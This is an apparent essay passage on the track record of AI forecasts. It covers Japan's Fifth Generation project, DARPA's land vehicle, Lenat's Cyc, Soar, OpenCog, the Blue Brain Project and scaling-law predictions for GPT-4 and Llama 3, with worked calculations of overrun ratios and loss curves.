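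The planners presented their ideas at a conference in 1981 and published them in 1982. They planned separate research on problem solving, storing knowledge, and communicating with computers in ordinary language. They also hoped for a Japanese–English translation program with a 100,000-word dictionary and 90% accuracy. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the main planning committee, made the most ambitious claim in Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, that "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". His colleague Hajime Karatsu wrote that people had always had to adapt to the machine and that in future the machine would follow their orders.

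Gaines, a computer scientist working in Canada, noticed early that some of these aims were much more definite than others. The same ministry was funding a separate conventional supercomputer project with a fixed target of 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. The Fifth Generation had a longer schedule and less specific objectives. He thought it looked like an attempt to combine every frontier technology in computer science, and asked, "What will we have at the end and why should we want it?"

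### What a logical inference is

The hardware did have a numerical target of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. The unit comes from logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, and the rule that X is Z's grandparent if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To answer whether Ann is Carl's grandparent, the computer matches the question to the rule, replaces the question with two smaller ones, and matches each of those to a fact. Each match is one logical inference, so the answer takes three.

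ICOT's first machine handled one inference at a time, with a target of 30,000 inferences per second. To reach 100 million per second, the engineers needed processors working in parallel, and they planned to use about 1,000.

A machine could make 100 million inferences a second and reach far fewer conclusions that a user would care about, because each inference was a small step. Engineers usually measured speed with a small program called *append*, which joins two lists by copying the first list one item at a time, with each item counted as one inference. *What is PIM?*, a one-page summary of ICOT's parallel inference machines, equates 250 million of these steps per second with about 3.6 billion ordinary machine instructions per second, or roughly 14 instructions per step. DARPA had noted in 1983 that applying a single expert-system rule could take tens of thousands of instructions.

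### What the evaluators found in 1992

Tärnlund was one of several foreign researchers who evaluated the project in 1992. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, he put the speed of a parallel machine at about 100 million inferences per second and judged that the project had "more than reached" its original target. He added that these might not quite be the same inferences as in the original plan. He didn't say why, but ICOT had changed programming languages during the project. A program in Prolog, the best-known logic language, can back out of a dead end and try another rule. A program in KL1, the language ICOT designed for its parallel machines, commits to one rule at each step, which makes the step simpler.

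ICOT's own figure was higher. *What is PIM?* gives 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second for one processor and about 250 million for the largest machine, which had 512 processors. The second figure seems to be the single-processor speed multiplied by the number of processors, and a real program would run slower because the processors have to wait for one another. The same calculation for the 256-processor model that ICOT demonstrated gives 77 to 154 million, which fits Tärnlund's estimate.

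ICOT reached the bottom of its range in about the ten years it had forecast, an overrun ratio of about 1. Few of the developers' forecasts in the earlier record did as well. Even by its own figure, however, ICOT fell short of the top of the range, 1 billion, by a factor of four. The top was the only figure that Gaines reported in 1984 as the ultimate goal.

The evaluators were less sure about the software and applications than about the hardware. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Haridi and Sundstrom congratulated ICOT on delivering "on time, nearly all what has been promised", but also called the project unfinished. Shapiro (1992) wrote that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but that its applications showed only that the approach was practical, whereas supporters had hoped to see its superiority "demonstrated beyond doubt" and commercial uses well under way.

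| Aim | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | About 100 million in Tärnlund's evaluation; about 250 million by ICOT's own calculation for its largest machine |
| About 1,000 processors | 512 in the largest model |
| A programming language to connect parallel hardware with knowledge applications | KL1 and an operating system worked on the machines, but ICOT only partly succeeded in carrying over Prolog's methods |
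| Ways of storing and using knowledge | ICOT built tools, which outside researchers had not yet evaluated |
| Conversation in ordinary language | ICOT had stopped treating it as the main goal by 1989 |
| Intelligence to match a human being's | Not reached |

The press gave more weight to the lower half of the table. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reproduces the *New York Times* report of 5 June 1992, which described the project as "fizzling to a close". The newspaper said ICOT had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. It cited as evidence the government's offer to give the software away to anyone, even foreigners. Shapiro saw the same offer as the fulfilment of the project's original plan to share its results with the world. He may be right about the intention, but companies would probably have objected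 to the offer if they had badly wanted to sell the software.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different standards. Tärnlund said he would judge the project "according to this plan and not the vision", and that plan concentrated on parallel inference, whereas the newspaper judged the vision. The evaluators also had a stake in the outcome. Bibel, whose *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) called it "an outstanding success", had shared the ICOT director Kazuhiro Fuchi's vision of logic since 1979 and had lectured at the 1981 conference. That closeness helped him understand the work but probably also made him generous. For the same reason, criticism from within this circle, such as Shapiro's remark about superiority, carries more weight.

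### Whether it was only basic research

Defenders of the project argue that its critics applied the wrong test. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that the project's main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. Judging the project by its influence on academic research and its benefits to other countries, the paper concludes that it fulfilled its purpose. It also notes that the research continued after government funding ended.

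This explanation predates the project's failure. In a 1984 interview with Creative Computing, two years into the project, Fuchi said that its purpose was "to develop basic technology", and that anyone looking for short-term benefits did not need a national project because individual companies could handle such things. None of the passages Gaines quotes from the original documents promises a product on sale by a certain date or a share of any market. Gaines thought the real motive was commercial, since chip makers would soon need consumers to buy their surplus output, but this was his own inference.

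The defence that the project was basic research therefore accounts for the lack of products, but not for the failure to deliver the abilities that had been forecast. Moto-oka had written that the systems' intelligence "will" improve to match a human being's, which is a forecast of what the research would produce, whether or not anyone sold it. Shapiro's evaluation quotes his own description from the early years, which gives the ultimate goal as integrated systems suitable for "the major computer applications of the next decade".

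ICOT also changed its emphasis during the project. In October 1989 it showed a 16-processor machine at a laboratory near Chicago. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* noted that the machine did not talk. Project leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had originally expected. Fuchi said that the main goal was now parallel processing rather than language comprehension, and that "from that point of view" progress was very satisfactory. The change may have been sensible, but the forecast has to be judged against the aims from 1982. People can now talk to computers in ordinary language, but the systems that make this possible do not descend from ICOT's machines, so they don't count as a late success for the original forecast.

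### Why the target lost its value

Setting a speed target for 1992 also meant implicitly forecasting how fast ordinary computers would be by then. In the early 1980s, specialised AI machines looked like the future, and Haridi and Sundstrom thought ICOT had responded well to that trend. From 1985 the industry moved clearly towards general-purpose hardware, but ICOT had a fixed ten-year plan and did not adjust.

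A simple calculation shows how sensitive such a plan is to its assumptions. If a special design starts out k times as fast as an ordinary computer, and ordinary computers get faster by a fraction g each year while the special design stays the same, then its lead lasts

T = ln k / ln(1 + g) years

In 1983 DARPA expected ordinary single-processor machines to improve by only 20 to 30% a year. At 25%, a tenfold lead over them would last a little over ten years, about the length of the Japanese project, but at 50% it would last less than six. The tenfold lead is only an illustration, and a real team would keep improving its design. Still, a manager who underestimated how fast ordinary computers would improve could meet every internal deadline and finish with a machine that nobody needed. The American makers of Lisp machines learned this first, when more powerful workstations displaced their products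 in the late 1980s.

Because ICOT wrote most of its software for its own machines, researchers elsewhere could not easily use it or report problems. ICOT lent some machines to other organisations, which made little use of them. Haridi and Sundstrom's main recommendation in 1992 was to move the software to computers that people already had.

Cheaper computers would have mattered less if fast inference had produced the hoped-for abilities. The theory was that many intelligent tasks come down to logical inference, so a machine that makes inferences thousands of times faster should handle much harder ones. But extra speed helps little with tasks that require a search. If a program has ten options at each step, looking d steps ahead means examining 10^d possibilities. Going from 30,000 inferences a second to 100 million is a speedup of about 3,300, or roughly 10^3.5, so the faster machine can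 look only three or four steps further in the same time. Roland describes AI researchers meeting this problem in the 1960s, when programs that worked in small artificial worlds failed to scale up to real ones. Better rules of thumb can avoid much of the search, but they have to come from knowledge. Feigenbaum's knowledge principle had already implied that lack of speed was not the main limitation.

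The switch from Prolog to KL1 made things worse. ICOT had used Prolog for much of its early natural-language work, and Haridi and Sundstrom report that it could not make effective use of that work after the switch. Outside researchers later found a way to combine the two approaches, but too late for the project to benefit. ICOT had improved the part of the system that had a numerical target, but in doing so had set back its natural-language research.

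The schedule left ICOT little time to discover any of this. According to Haridi and Sundstrom, ICOT spent most of its last four years building the prototypes it had designed in the middle of the project. They would have preferred to fund the work in stages, setting each stage's goals based on the one before. Shapiro instead attributed the weak applications to the artificial setting in which ICOT developed them, and he believed that the people who need an application should build it. The two explanations are compatible, and under either, a developer learns whether a system is useful only after outsiders have tried it.

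### The dated milestones of Strategic Computing

DARPA's programme, partly a response to the Japanese one, is a useful comparison because it set dates for abilities as well as machine speeds. DARPA wrote that "the goals are achievable", so the milestones are weak forecasts as well as targets, but it also warned that the plan would change as the technology developed.

For speech recognition, the programme's 1983 goal was to have a system by 1992 that could recognise sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, spoken by anyone, with moderate background noise. According to Roland, such systems were running by the end of the programme, and the results exceeded the plan's numerical goals.

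The autonomous land vehicle project had more difficulty. Its planners imagined a military scout that could drive itself up to 50 km across country and travel at up to 60 km/h. Leighty and Lane (1985), in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, list a demonstration for every year to 1990. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) records what the vehicle did.

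| Year | Planned demonstration | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h | 1 km at an average of 3 km/h |
| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | 4 km at 10 km/h |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h | Several kilometres across country at 3.5 to 5 km/h; on the road, a top speed of 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles |

Leighty and Lane report better performance for 1985, including 5 km at 10 km/h by the end of the year, but their paper is dated October, so that result may have been partly an expectation. By the National Research Council's figures, the vehicle was about a year behind schedule on roads and roughly on time across country, a small error for a technology that hardly existed in 1983. The later goals were much more ambitious. Leighty and Lane list a 1990 goal of 50 km of roads at up to 50 km/h. The National Research Council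 gives the original goal for that year as 80 km/h, so planners had apparently lowered it within two years. When the programme ended in 1989, its vehicle could follow roads only in dry conditions and daylight.

The cross-country result also depended on the team choosing routes free of obstacles under about two or three feet high, which the sensors could not detect. Even then, the vehicle completed only about three-quarters of its runs. The National Research Council warns that the speeds do not show how the vehicle would have performed on unknown ground. A military scout spends most of its time on such ground, so the 1987 demonstration could meet its specification and still leave the army without a usable vehicle.

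A different system reached 80 km/h on roads in 1991, about a year after the original date. It used a neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving. Most researchers in machine perception had ignored neural networks for nearly twenty years.

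## Forecasts that kept moving: Cyc and the cognitive architectures

Expert systems failed on cases their rules didn't cover, and AI researchers disagreed about what the programs lacked. Lenat thought they lacked everyday knowledge, while others thought they lacked the right overall design for a mind, or enough biological detail. Each view led to forecasts that a machine would become intelligent once its builders had supplied the missing part. A missed date does not refute a theory like this, because its supporters can always decide that the machine needs more of the missing part than they had thought, and move the date.

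### Why Lenat wanted to enter the knowledge by hand

Lenat's theory came from watching his own programs stall. In the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) describes how AM discovered division by looking for the inverse of multiplication. After more such successes, it drifted back to elementary arithmetic and stopped. Lenat concluded that a program that knows little soon runs out of things it can learn. In 1984, however, he and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's success to the close fit between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language AM used. If so, AM may have stalled because Lisp was poorly suited to expressing other kinds of ideas, a problem that more facts would not have solved.

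Lenat and two colleagues published the plan for Cyc in 1985. Staff would start by writing the facts in encyclopedia articles, and the unstated knowledge behind them, in a formal language. One example was: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To make the same inference, a program needs the facts that only living people can be sad, that news of famous people spreads widely, and that people take an interest in their rivals.

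Each new fact would then take less work to add than the one before. Staff could find a similar entry, copy it and change the details, and the program could help by drawing analogies. For example, if it contained an analogy between treating an infection and fighting a war, and a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it could propose a medical version of the rule and fill in most of it.

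Eventually the program would know enough to read. Reading takes knowledge because ordinary language is ambiguous. Lenat gave the examples "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box" in 1995. Anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal pens can tell which pen each sentence means. A program with enough of this knowledge could interpret most sentences by itself, leaving people to correct its mistakes.

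The crossover that Lenat forecast for 1994 is the point at which reading becomes cheaper than typing. Let h be the cost of entering one fact by hand, and c(K) the cost of getting a fact from a text, corrections included, when the program already knows K facts. According to the theory, c(K) falls as K grows, and the crossover comes at the size K* where c(K*) = h. If the staff add r facts a year, the wait is

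T = (K* − K) / r years

Lenat could count K and measure r, but could only guess K*. After missing a date, he could raise that guess without changing the rest of the theory.

### Lenat's forecasts from 1985 to 2016

The 1985 plan was the most careful of the forecasts. A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. Lenat and his colleagues estimated that the work would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day, and they gave themselves roughly a decade. They also proposed to check their theory along the way by tracking how many new common-sense entries each new article required. The average in 1985 was dozens, and they guessed that it would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles.

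The plan listed what the team would do about each kind of failure. If after a few years Cyc could not represent one example of each of about 400 kinds of article, it would be time "to rethink the entire project". For most of the other failures, the remedy was more staff, better tools or a redesigned language. If connecting Cyc to other AI programs did not improve them, the plan suggested that Cyc might not have passed the "knee of the curve", and that the team might have to wait until Cyc was nearly full size. On that reasoning, poor results from a half-built Cyc were not evidence against the theory.

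By 1989 Lenat had about half a million entries. He expected 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, at about the time of the crossover. In 1990 Lenat and R. V. Guha published a midterm report that included an argument for how and why the project "might conclude" after five more years. This wording was more tentative than the "we expect" of 1989, although the date had hardly changed.

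It had not concluded in 1995 either. Lenat wrote then that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" and that his hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years were "very high", which is too weak to score as a forecast. He also described the original aim as "manually crafting a million axioms", about the number Cyc had by then. In 1989, however, he had said that a program needed "tens of millions" of facts, rules and stories.

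The dates in the press moved further. A 1991 article put the break-even point at about 10 million facts, to be reached in 1994 or 1995. Ten years later, Lenat planned to release part of Cyc free as OpenCyc so that the public could help. He expected volunteers to bring Cyc to 100 million assertions, roughly what a typical person knows, by 2007, according to reports from 2001 and 2002. According to a 2005 profile, it could easily take another two decades before Cyc underlay countless other programs. Lenat's light-hearted 2008 retrospective, *The Voice of the Turtle*, listed ten things that had delayed strong AI.

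MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a new company, Lucid, was bringing Cyc to market, partly because of what Lenat called "the doneness of Cyc". He said work remained, but that most of the missing knowledge belonged to specialized fields such as finance or oncology.

| Year | What Lenat said or expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
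| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles in roughly a decade | By 1995 he was reporting progress in general assertions and no longer in articles |
| 1989 | 5 million entries by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, then learning mostly on its own | About 1 million assertions in 1995, and no crossover |
| 1990 | The project might conclude in five years | It continued at a new company, Cycorp |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and learning within ten years | No crossover by 2005 |
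| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million by the 2020s |
| 2008 | Ten reasons why strong AI was late | The crossover was by then 14 years overdue |
| 2016 | General knowledge largely complete | Staff still checked every general rule by hand in 2023 |

The last result comes from a paper that Lenat published with the psychologist Gary Marcus shortly before Lenat died in 2023. Lenat wrote that various tools had sped up the work but that a person still checked each axiom before it went into Cyc. Lucid worked in much the same way in 2016. Its chief executive told MIT Technology Review that for each customer the company interviewed experts, read documents and put what it learned into Cyc.

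### Comparing the forecast size with the actual size

The number of assertions in Cyc was only a fiftieth of the number of entries forecast for the end of 1994, but the two units are not directly comparable. In the 1980s Cyc stored its knowledge in frames, which are records with a slot for each property of a thing. This format was awkward for a statement such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, so the team changed to a form of logic. One assertion in the new language could replace many entries. For example, Lenat says that a single assertion that Cyc's thousand or so occupations are mostly separate replaces about a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons."

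For this reason he called the exact number of assertions "a red herring". His objection was reasonable, but he had chosen size as the measure himself in 1989. For Cyc to have met the forecast, the average assertion would have to contain as much knowledge as 50 of the old entries. The rule about occupations contains far more than that, but "Surgeons are doctors" is worth about one entry. Cyc was therefore probably well short of the forecast, though nobody can say by how much.

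The amount of work per assertion is a better test of the theory, because it should fall if the theory is right. In 1995 Lenat put the effort so far at one person-century. Yuret put it at two in an outside review, *The binding roots of symbolic AI* (1996). Those figures give 5,000 to 10,000 assertions per person-year. By 2001, Hiltzik reports, Cyc had more than 1.4 million assertions and had taken an estimated 500 person-years. The extra 400,000 or so assertions had taken at least 300 person-years, or about 1,300 assertions per person-year. The staff were doing more than data entry by then, and all these totals are rough, but they show no sign that Cyc was learning faster as it knew more.

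The later figures are more favorable to Lenat's prediction. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) gives final totals of about 30 million assertions and 2,000 person-years, which implies about 19,000 assertions per person-year after 2001. Some of this may be the effect Lenat predicted. Facts for particular customers may also be much easier to enter than common sense, since they often already exist in databases and manuals. Without a breakdown of assertions by type, the two explanations can't be separated.

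### How late Cyc was, on different accounts of success

The overrun ratio for Cyc's ten-year schedule can be almost anything from 1 upwards, depending on what one accepts as finishing.

| What counts as success | When Cyc reached it | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A million axioms entered by hand, the aim as Lenat described it in 1995 | By November 1995 | About 1.1 |
| General knowledge complete enough to sell, as Lenat announced in 2016 | March 2016 | About 3.2 |
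| Learning mostly on its own and from texts, the forecast of 1989 | Not by mid-2023 | Above 3.8 |
| General intelligence | Never, in Liu's judgement | No finite value |

The third row is the fair one because it uses the words Lenat published before the deadline. The first two use descriptions he gave afterwards, when he knew what Cyc had achieved. He need not have been trying to mislead anyone, since people who have spent ten or thirty years on a project naturally describe its aim in terms of what they have built. Hiltzik also quotes Lenat later calling the work "a 20-year detour", although it had been scheduled to take ten years.

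A consortium of technology companies supported Cyc for its first decade, the whole period of the original forecast, so low funding is a poor explanation for the miss. Later the project had to bring in its own revenue, and in 2005 Lenat guessed that perhaps half its funding moved the work in the direction it needed to go. Even if each year from 1995 to 2016 counts as only half a year of real work, the total by 2016, including the first decade, is about 21 years, twice the schedule.

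### Liu's history and the case for Cyc

Yuxi Liu's essay, based on a large collection of archived material, is the harshest account of Cyc. Liu says that the project has failed, after $200 million and "repeated predictions of imminent breakthrough". Lenat's papers support most of this, since they contain the theory as Liu describes it, the dated forecast of 1989 and another with the same horizon a year later. They support "repeated predictions" less well after that, because in the 1995 article Lenat wrote of hopes, and the later dates come mainly from journalists. He seems to have become more careful in print while remaining just as optimistic in interviews.

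Liu also finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and thinks Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. The secrecy makes the evidence harder to assess. Hiltzik reports that Cyc outscored a dozen other AI systems combined when the Pentagon tested them on difficult strategic questions in 1998, but he got this result from the company. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who tried Cyc for two and a half hours, was impressed when it spotted contradictions between databases, but it failed when he asked "Can people run?" (Hiltzik dates the visit to 1984, when the project had barely begun; 1994 is much more likely.) Cycorp said it later fixed the flaw. Still, if Cyc had learned to read, Cycorp would have had strong reason to show it in public.

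Defenders of Cyc mostly defend its purpose. Benjamin Kuipers, a former adviser who disagreed with parts of Lenat's method, told Hiltzik that a knowledge base covering all of common sense was "an absolutely critical goal in AI". *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) agrees "wholeheartedly" that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, and treats how to encode it as a separate question. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) says that the goal of a broad knowledge resource like Cyc "still persists". Its 32 authors include Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group has long built its own systems on Cyc's concepts. Several of the 32 have worked at Cycorp or with its technology, so they aren't neutral, but they know better than most what it was useful for.

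Lenat's forecast was wrong by decades, even if Cyc was worth building and AI still needs something like it.

In 1995 Lenat wrote that statistics could not settle questions such as who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and who they are if "feared" becomes "advocated". By about 2020, language models, which learn from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of text, were answering roughly nine in ten puzzles of this kind correctly on a standard test. Lenat was probably right that understanding language takes a great deal of knowledge. But his forecast also depended on the claim that people had to enter much of that knowledge before a machine could learn the rest from text, and that claim turned out to be false.

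### When a moving date is a sign of bias

An honest forecaster can keep saying "ten years" for a long time without making an error. Suppose an event has a 6.7% chance of happening in any year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it hasn't happened after ten years is 0.933^10, or about one half, so the median wait is ten years. If it doesn't happen in the first decade, the median wait is still ten years, and the correct forecast is now a date ten years later than the original one.

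This defence weakens with time. If "ten years" is right as a median, the chance of still waiting is one in four after 20 years and about one in 15 after 39. The defence also suits a lucky discovery, which may be equally likely every year, better than it suits Cyc, which was supposed to get closer with each fact that the staff typed in. If the remaining distance does not shrink despite steady work, either the work isn't helping or nobody knew how far there was to go. Lenat's case looks mostly like the second, since his published figures for the knowledge Cyc would need ranged from 1 million to 100 million and went both up and down over time.

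### Soar: a design for a mind, without a date

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind. It specifies what kinds of memory the system has, how it chooses what to do next and how it learns. These stay the same for every task, and only the knowledge changes. Lenat believed that AI mainly lacked knowledge, whereas people who build architectures think the main thing missing is the right organisation.

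Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the early 1980s, is one of the oldest cognitive architectures that researchers still use. It works towards a goal by choosing one step at a time. When its rules do not settle which step to take, it treats the choice as a new problem, solves it and stores the answer as a new rule, so that it doesn't have to stop at the same place again.

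In a 1987 article, the three described their ultimate goal as a system that could perform the full range of cognitive tasks and learn about all of them. They set no date for it, so it can't be scored as a forecast. Thirty years earlier, Newell had put his name to four predictions with a ten-year deadline, and that experience may have made him more cautious. Soar did prove useful. In October 1997, a program built on it flew simulated American military aircraft in a large 48-hour exercise. But Soar has not come near performing the full range of human tasks.

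Soar's builders gave no date, which kept them from being wrong but left planners with nothing to use. Omitting dates also skews the historical record, because a list of dated forecasts will include Lenat but not Laird. Muehlhauser suspected a similar skew in the record of the field's early years.

### OpenCog: ten years, if enough people try

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, was much more willing to name a date. In 2006 he gave a talk called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*. The singularity is a hoped-for or feared time when machines smarter than people cause very rapid change. Goertzel's theory is that general intelligence will emerge when several methods of learning and reasoning share one memory and help each other when they get stuck. In 2008 he launched OpenCog, a free software project for building such a system.

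The singularity had not arrived by 2016, but Goertzel could fairly answer that the world had not made the serious effort his forecast depended on. For most of those ten years, OpenCog relied on volunteers, small contracts and some research money from Hong Kong. Its funding was far less than large technology companies were spending on other kinds of AI.

The condition became a weaker defense of the forecast in December 2017, when SingularityNET, a company Goertzel had co-founded, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. The money was for both research and a marketplace for AI services, so OpenCog did not get all of it. OpenCog's developers later began a thorough redesign, called Hyperon, which suggests that the earlier version needed more than additional programmers. But the title of the 2006 talk gives no sum, so nobody can say whether $36 million, or some part of it, was enough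 for the ten years to begin.

### Markram's brain simulation: a forecast that got its money

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, thought the missing ingredient was biological detail. His Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, set out to simulate brain tissue cell by cell, including each neuron's shape and electrical behaviour. In July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that his team could do it within ten years. He said that if they succeeded, they would send a hologram to give a talk.

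Markram then received more money than almost any other builder in this history. In 2013 the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project under his leadership, planning to spend about €1 billion over ten years. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and he soon lost control of it. The project ended in 2023, having spent roughly €600 million and produced mainly research tools and brain maps.

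In 2015, Markram's team published the simulation work's best-known result, a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 3 million times as many. The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024 without having simulated a human brain. More than 15 years had passed since the talk, so the overrun ratio was above 1.5. The forecast also fails if the ten years are counted from 2013, when the large grant arrived.

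Markram's forecast has not come true by the standard he applied to IBM. In November 2009, when IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, he complained publicly that its neurons were little more than points and that calling it a cat's brain was deceptive. Other groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but those networks use very simple neurons of the kind he had ruled out.

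### Whether "it was never funded" is an excuse

Goertzel's 2006 forecast was conditional, like the Dartmouth organisers' forecast for their summer. If the support it depended on never came, the forecast was never tested, so it counts as neither right nor wrong and is not evidence that ten years was a good estimate.

Planners should not adopt the conditional date as their own forecast, because the money may never arrive. Suppose a developer believes that the project has a 60% chance of success with full funding and no real chance without it. If the funding has a 10% chance of arriving, the overall chance of success is 6%. A developer who sincerely gives the 60% figure can therefore leave listeners with an estimate ten times too high.

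A refusal to fund the work is also weak evidence about the 60%, because funders turn down projects partly on expert advice that the plan will not work. Experts are sometimes wrong, as the long neglect of neural networks shows, but a developer who blames every delay on a lack of money assumes they were wrong in this case.

Cyc and the Human Brain Project suggest that a lack of funding is usually a weak excuse for missing a forecast. Lenat got his decade of support and Markram got hundreds of millions of euros, and both missed by a wide margin. Two cases can't establish a rule, and large grants bring their own problems, such as the disputes that led to Markram losing his position. Still, these cases are the closest thing available to a test of what happens when builders of this kind get what they ask for, and they make it hard to believe that OpenCog lacked only money.

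A developer can make a conditional forecast testable by dividing it into stages and stating the cost of each. Goertzel could have said what OpenCog would be able to do after two years and the first $2 million, and a funder could have judged the ten-year claim by that result. The 1985 plan for Cyc included a measure that could have been used in the same way, the number of new common-sense entries each additional article required. In 1989 Lenat reported that each new fact was taking "less and less work", but his article gave no figures. His backers would have learned more about the crossover from a yearly table of that number than from any of the dates.

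## Predicting the next model: training curves and abilities

Companies that train language models have a numerical measure of progress, which Lenat's backers lacked when judging whether Cyc was getting closer to learning on its own. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls so regularly with more computing power that a company can often forecast it before starting an expensive run. But the loss doesn't directly measure what the model will be able to do, so a company can forecast the loss accurately and still be badly wrong about the model's abilities.

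### How a scaling law works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss, also known as cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

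Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common form of the curve is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−k)

where C is the compute and E is a floor that more compute cannot get below, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E, A and k by fitting the curve to small training runs.

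Suppose a lab trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and they reach losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.1. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.5 and the second by 0.4, which is 80% as much. On a curve of this form, every further tenfold increase also brings 80% of the previous improvement. That gives E = 0.5, A = 2.5 and k = 0.097. For a run with 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times the largest test run, the forecast is

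L = 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.8^6 ≈ 1.16

Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the third model's loss had been 2.12 instead of 2.10, the same calculation would have given 1.32, so an error of 0.02 in one measurement would have changed the forecast by 0.16. A careful lab therefore fits the curve to many runs and keeps everything except the scale as similar as possible.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

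OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss without using any results from that run. It based the prediction on models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data so that the model could not memorise it. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

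This was a far better forecast than Lenat's or Simon's because the staff predicted an exact quantity before anyone could know the answer. It was also much easier to make, because the run was already under way and nobody had to invent anything. OpenAI published the forecast only after it had succeeded, and the report omitted GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

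OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model passes a problem if its program runs correctly. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the staff extrapolated the average of −ln(pass rate), which fell along a power curve as compute grew, much as the loss does. A smooth fall in this quantity can look like a sudden gain in the pass rate itself. For example, if −ln(pass rate) halves three times, a pass rate of 0.1% rises to 3%, then 18%, then 42%.

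The method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, since nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate of zero. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It showed the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for most of the other groups were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Staff recorded the predictions before training finished, which makes them good evidence, but they did not cover the problems that would have revealed most about what was new in GPT-4.

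For one task, extending the trend from earlier models would have wrongly forecast a further decline in performance. Models had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking given the odds, regardless of whether it won or lost. OpenAI's larger models had been getting worse at this, apparently because the outcome misled them, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

### Meta's two-step forecast for Llama 3

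Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step forecast of the finished model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Meta first predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, using a curve fitted to small models trained with up to 10^22 operations. It then converted that probability into the percentage of questions the model would get right by fitting an S-shaped curve, because accuracy starts near the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%.

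The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models. It scored slightly better than forecast. Splitting the forecast into steps was useful because a miss could be traced to one of them. If the model gave the right answers the expected probability but got too few questions right, the error would be in the conversion from probability to score.

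For the conversion, Meta supplemented the small runs with its earlier Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute and already did fairly well on the test. A company can't do this for an ability that none of its models has yet shown. Answering school science questions was also a familiar ability by 2024, and forecasting it successfully gives little reason to trust the same method for, say, finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

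### Whether abilities appear suddenly

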